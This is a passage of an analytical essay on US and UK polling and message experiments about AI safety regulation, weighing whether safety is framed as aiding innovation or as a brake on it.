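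People may make a claim because they benefit from it, but that doesn't show the claim is false. Investors in AI startups have a reason to say that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and for many rules this is true. Safety researchers who call their field underfunded would benefit from more funding, and they may also be right.

### Where "four in five" comes from

Wiblin also said that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure comes from a nationally representative 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop capabilities as quickly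 as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

Wiblin's version leaves out data security. Someone worried about leaked medical records might choose that answer in Gallup's survey without having a view on frontier AI. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted to maintain, so someone content with existing law could choose the same answer as someone who wanted a much stricter one. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

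The result is good evidence that few Americans would give up safety rules for speed, but much weaker evidence that four in five want new laws or a deliberate slowdown.

### When the question names innovation, China or jobs

Other pollsters have described the downside of safety differently. Change Research mentioned slower innovation in a March 2025 survey of US voters (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about China on 12–15 December 2025 (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Its poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026 set innovation against the public interest (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters about foreign competitors on 10–11 June and published its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026).

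| Date | Safety option | Other option | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI "safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk increases | 62–20 |
| December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80–20 |
| May 2026 | Protecting public interests | Promoting innovation | 80–19 |
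| June 2026 | More government review of advanced models before release | No new review requirements, and help for American companies to develop AI quickly | 69–19 |

Safety comes out ahead on every question, but the questions differ too much to calculate the effect of mentioning innovation or China. For example, the lowest figure came from a question about "strict" rules, while Gallup asked about maintaining rules.

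Leaving the trade-off out of a survey question doesn't necessarily produce a larger majority either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That is 15 points below Gallup's figure, probably in part because people satisfied with current rules had no reason to say "too little".

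In Change Research's polling, most people support stricter AI rules even when the question mentions China, but most also value America's lead. In April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most did, and that more Republicans favoured the stricter rules than opposed them. In the firm's 2025 survey, 65% called preserving America's lead a worthwhile goal, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

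An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked adults how important various goals were for the government. About eight in ten said protecting workers was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People could rate every goal highly, so these answers don't show which goals they would give up for others. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

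Poll results can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was compulsory safeguards, only 21% did. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show that a pause is most people's first choice.

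In the most striking result from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred compulsory safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The report says its survey's central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument, but this one mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control, and no downside for companies or innovation. Support for government testing was 59% when the survey warned that it could slow American AI development. The two proposals were different, so the warning may explain only part of the gap. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, which can make a sample less representative.

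### What the midterms measured

Some advocates treat the elections of November 2026 as a vote for AI safety. The exit polls offer only limited support for this view because their main questions were about data centres. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* by Nazzaro and Frazin. Three-quarters would oppose one in their own community. Lau and colleagues describe the same poll as covering "AI and data centers" and think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI.

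People oppose data centres for many reasons. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August opposed local construction. Asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Congress could respond to most of these complaints without funding safety research.

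CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centres. By "harm", they could have meant lost jobs or higher electricity prices as easily as a loss of control over AI.

It is also hard to tell from the results whether Leading the Future's message persuaded anyone. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates, but also list the economy, fuel prices and corruption among voters' main concerns. Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so a candidate could have lost despite an effective advertisement about AI.

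### Experiments with messages

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to see different versions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the closest test of safety messages against innovation messages. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

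Each person compared pairs of imaginary AI regulations. Each regulation's purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The other features were whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because a computer assigned all the features at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

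A safety purpose raised the chance that someone would choose a regulation by 12 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 56% against 44%. The effect was roughly four times as large as that of either other feature. However, in about 43% of pairs the two regulations had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed,

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%,

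which gives p ≈ 61%. The preference is clear, but much smaller than the majorities of 80% in some polls. One reason may be that the experiment offered two kinds of regulation, whereas Gallup's alternative to safety was to reduce the rules. People also had other features to consider, and the main results include those who failed an attention check.

Safety's advantage was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and not statistically significant in China. Political ideology made no difference, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. People with high incomes, high education and professional jobs favoured it less, which may help explain why governments emphasise innovation more than voters do.

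The experiment can't test the complement framing, because it presented safety and innovation as alternatives. Nobody read that safety would help innovation.

*UK Compass*, a British study by the research group Diffusion, came closer to testing the complement message but lacked a proper comparison. It reports a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. Participants listened to five political messages, turned a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each one, and afterwards gave a considered rating. The innovation message promised to make Britain a leader in "trusted AI" through clear, risk-based rules.

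The innovation message scored highest of the five after ten seconds, at 62.5, but its considered rating of 67.1 was the lowest. A message about giving Britain's AI Security Institute power to test and switch off unsafe systems ended at 72.7, and one about protecting workers at 72.2. The message about long-term risks began at only 53.9, but many people warmed to it on reflection. Among voters whom Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, it reached 77, compared with 60.7 for the innovation message.

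Diffusion concludes that a named culprit, a concrete harm and a clear remedy persuade people. This is plausible, but the messages also differed in subject, tone and policy, so the study can't show which difference mattered. A message promising trusted AI might have done better if it had named an accountable regulator.

Experiments on messages about catastrophe mostly compare them with messages about other harms. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed to test several messages in Britain and the United States. In the group's randomised British trial of 3,467 adults, published in March 2026, messages about environmental harm made people most willing to act, scoring 100 on the group's index. Messages about job losses scored 58 and those about human extinction scored 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends talking about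 jobs, relationships and mental health.

These results are useful for organising a protest, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is a poor argument for a research grant. A grant may depend on a few officials who have read the evidence, rather than on getting thousands of people to act. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about catastrophe raised concern about it without lowering concern about immediate harms.

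None of these studies directly compares the complement and brake framings. A good test would describe the same safety programme to everyone and randomly assign people to three groups. One group would read that the programme would help companies innovate, another that it might slow them down but was worth the delay, and the third would read neither claim. Researchers would measure support, present an opposing argument, and then measure support again, since Diffusion's results suggest that a first impression can fade.

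### How far apart people think they are

Psychologists use the term false polarisation for cases in which opposing sides think they disagree more than they do. To measure it, researchers ask people for their own views and for their guesses about the other side, and calculate

false polarisation = perceived gap − actual gap.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported compulsory safety tests before release. If Democrats guessed that only 50% of Republicans did, they would perceive a 22-point gap that didn't exist. The survey didn't collect such guesses, so it can show that the actual gap is small but not whether people exaggerate it.

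In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that something similar has happened among people who work on AI. They focus on the supposed conflict between "AI ethics", which stresses present harms, and "AI safety", which stresses future ones, but they think the lessons also apply to disputes over how fast to develop AI. They find stereotypes of each camp in the press, blogs and social media, and also much common ground between the two. They don't measure how wrong each side is about the other.

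One of their remedies is for people to say publicly when they agree with the other side. Dean Ball did this when he signed the frontier employees' letter despite opposing a licensing agency. Other sceptics of regulation can see from his signature that their opponents aren't the only ones who support preparing for a slowdown.

Political groups can also gain from making opponents look more extreme. In June 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project linked a set of fake social media accounts to Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future. One account, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI, attacked innovation, and posted memes that promoted violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy". Anyone who took the account for a typical safety advocate would have gotten a badly distorted view of the field.

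But some of the disagreement is real. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Among experts and politicians, someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control may want the opposite policies from someone who is more afraid of losing to China, even if they understand each other perfectly.

### What each framing costs its users

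The complement framing has won support for safety research from people who would never back a slowdown. But it also encourages governments to judge the research by its economic benefits. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two projects. The first makes AI agents more reliable and adds £60 million to companies' revenue. The second lowers the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, which is worth £100 million on average but adds no revenue. The second is the better use of public money, but a minister who has promised growth will find the first much easier to defend. British ministers partly avoid this problem by counting protection from attacks as an economic benefit.

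The framing also fails when safety does slow a product. Someone who claimed that safety and innovation never conflict would have had nothing useful to tell the biologists whose requests to Claude Fable 5 went to a weaker model. The protection may have been worth the inconvenience, but that argument accepts that there was a tradeoff.

Advocates who use the brake framing can give this answer from the start. But opponents can accuse them of obstruction, and may extend the accusation to research that wouldn't slow anything. Wiblin, for instance, wants Congress to fund the federal testing center properly and calls it the likely home of US AI regulation. A senator who opposes regulation could take that as a reason to refuse the money. By contrast, the bill that would put both security and innovation in the center's name passed its committee unanimously.

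Public distrust makes both framings less persuasive when companies use them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults supported federal power to block a risky AI system, but it also found doubts about rules drafted by the industry. People may hear a company's promise of safe innovation as advertising and its call for a slowdown as an attempt to stop its rivals.

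A serious accident could change how well each framing persuades. Wiblin expects that the public might then want the government to interfere with AI companies, and that a simple demand to ban superintelligence would spread. Accusing safety advocates of obstruction would become much less persuasive. Advocates who had spent years promising that safety would never slow anything down would find it hard to argue for a delay, even if they had come to think one was necessary.
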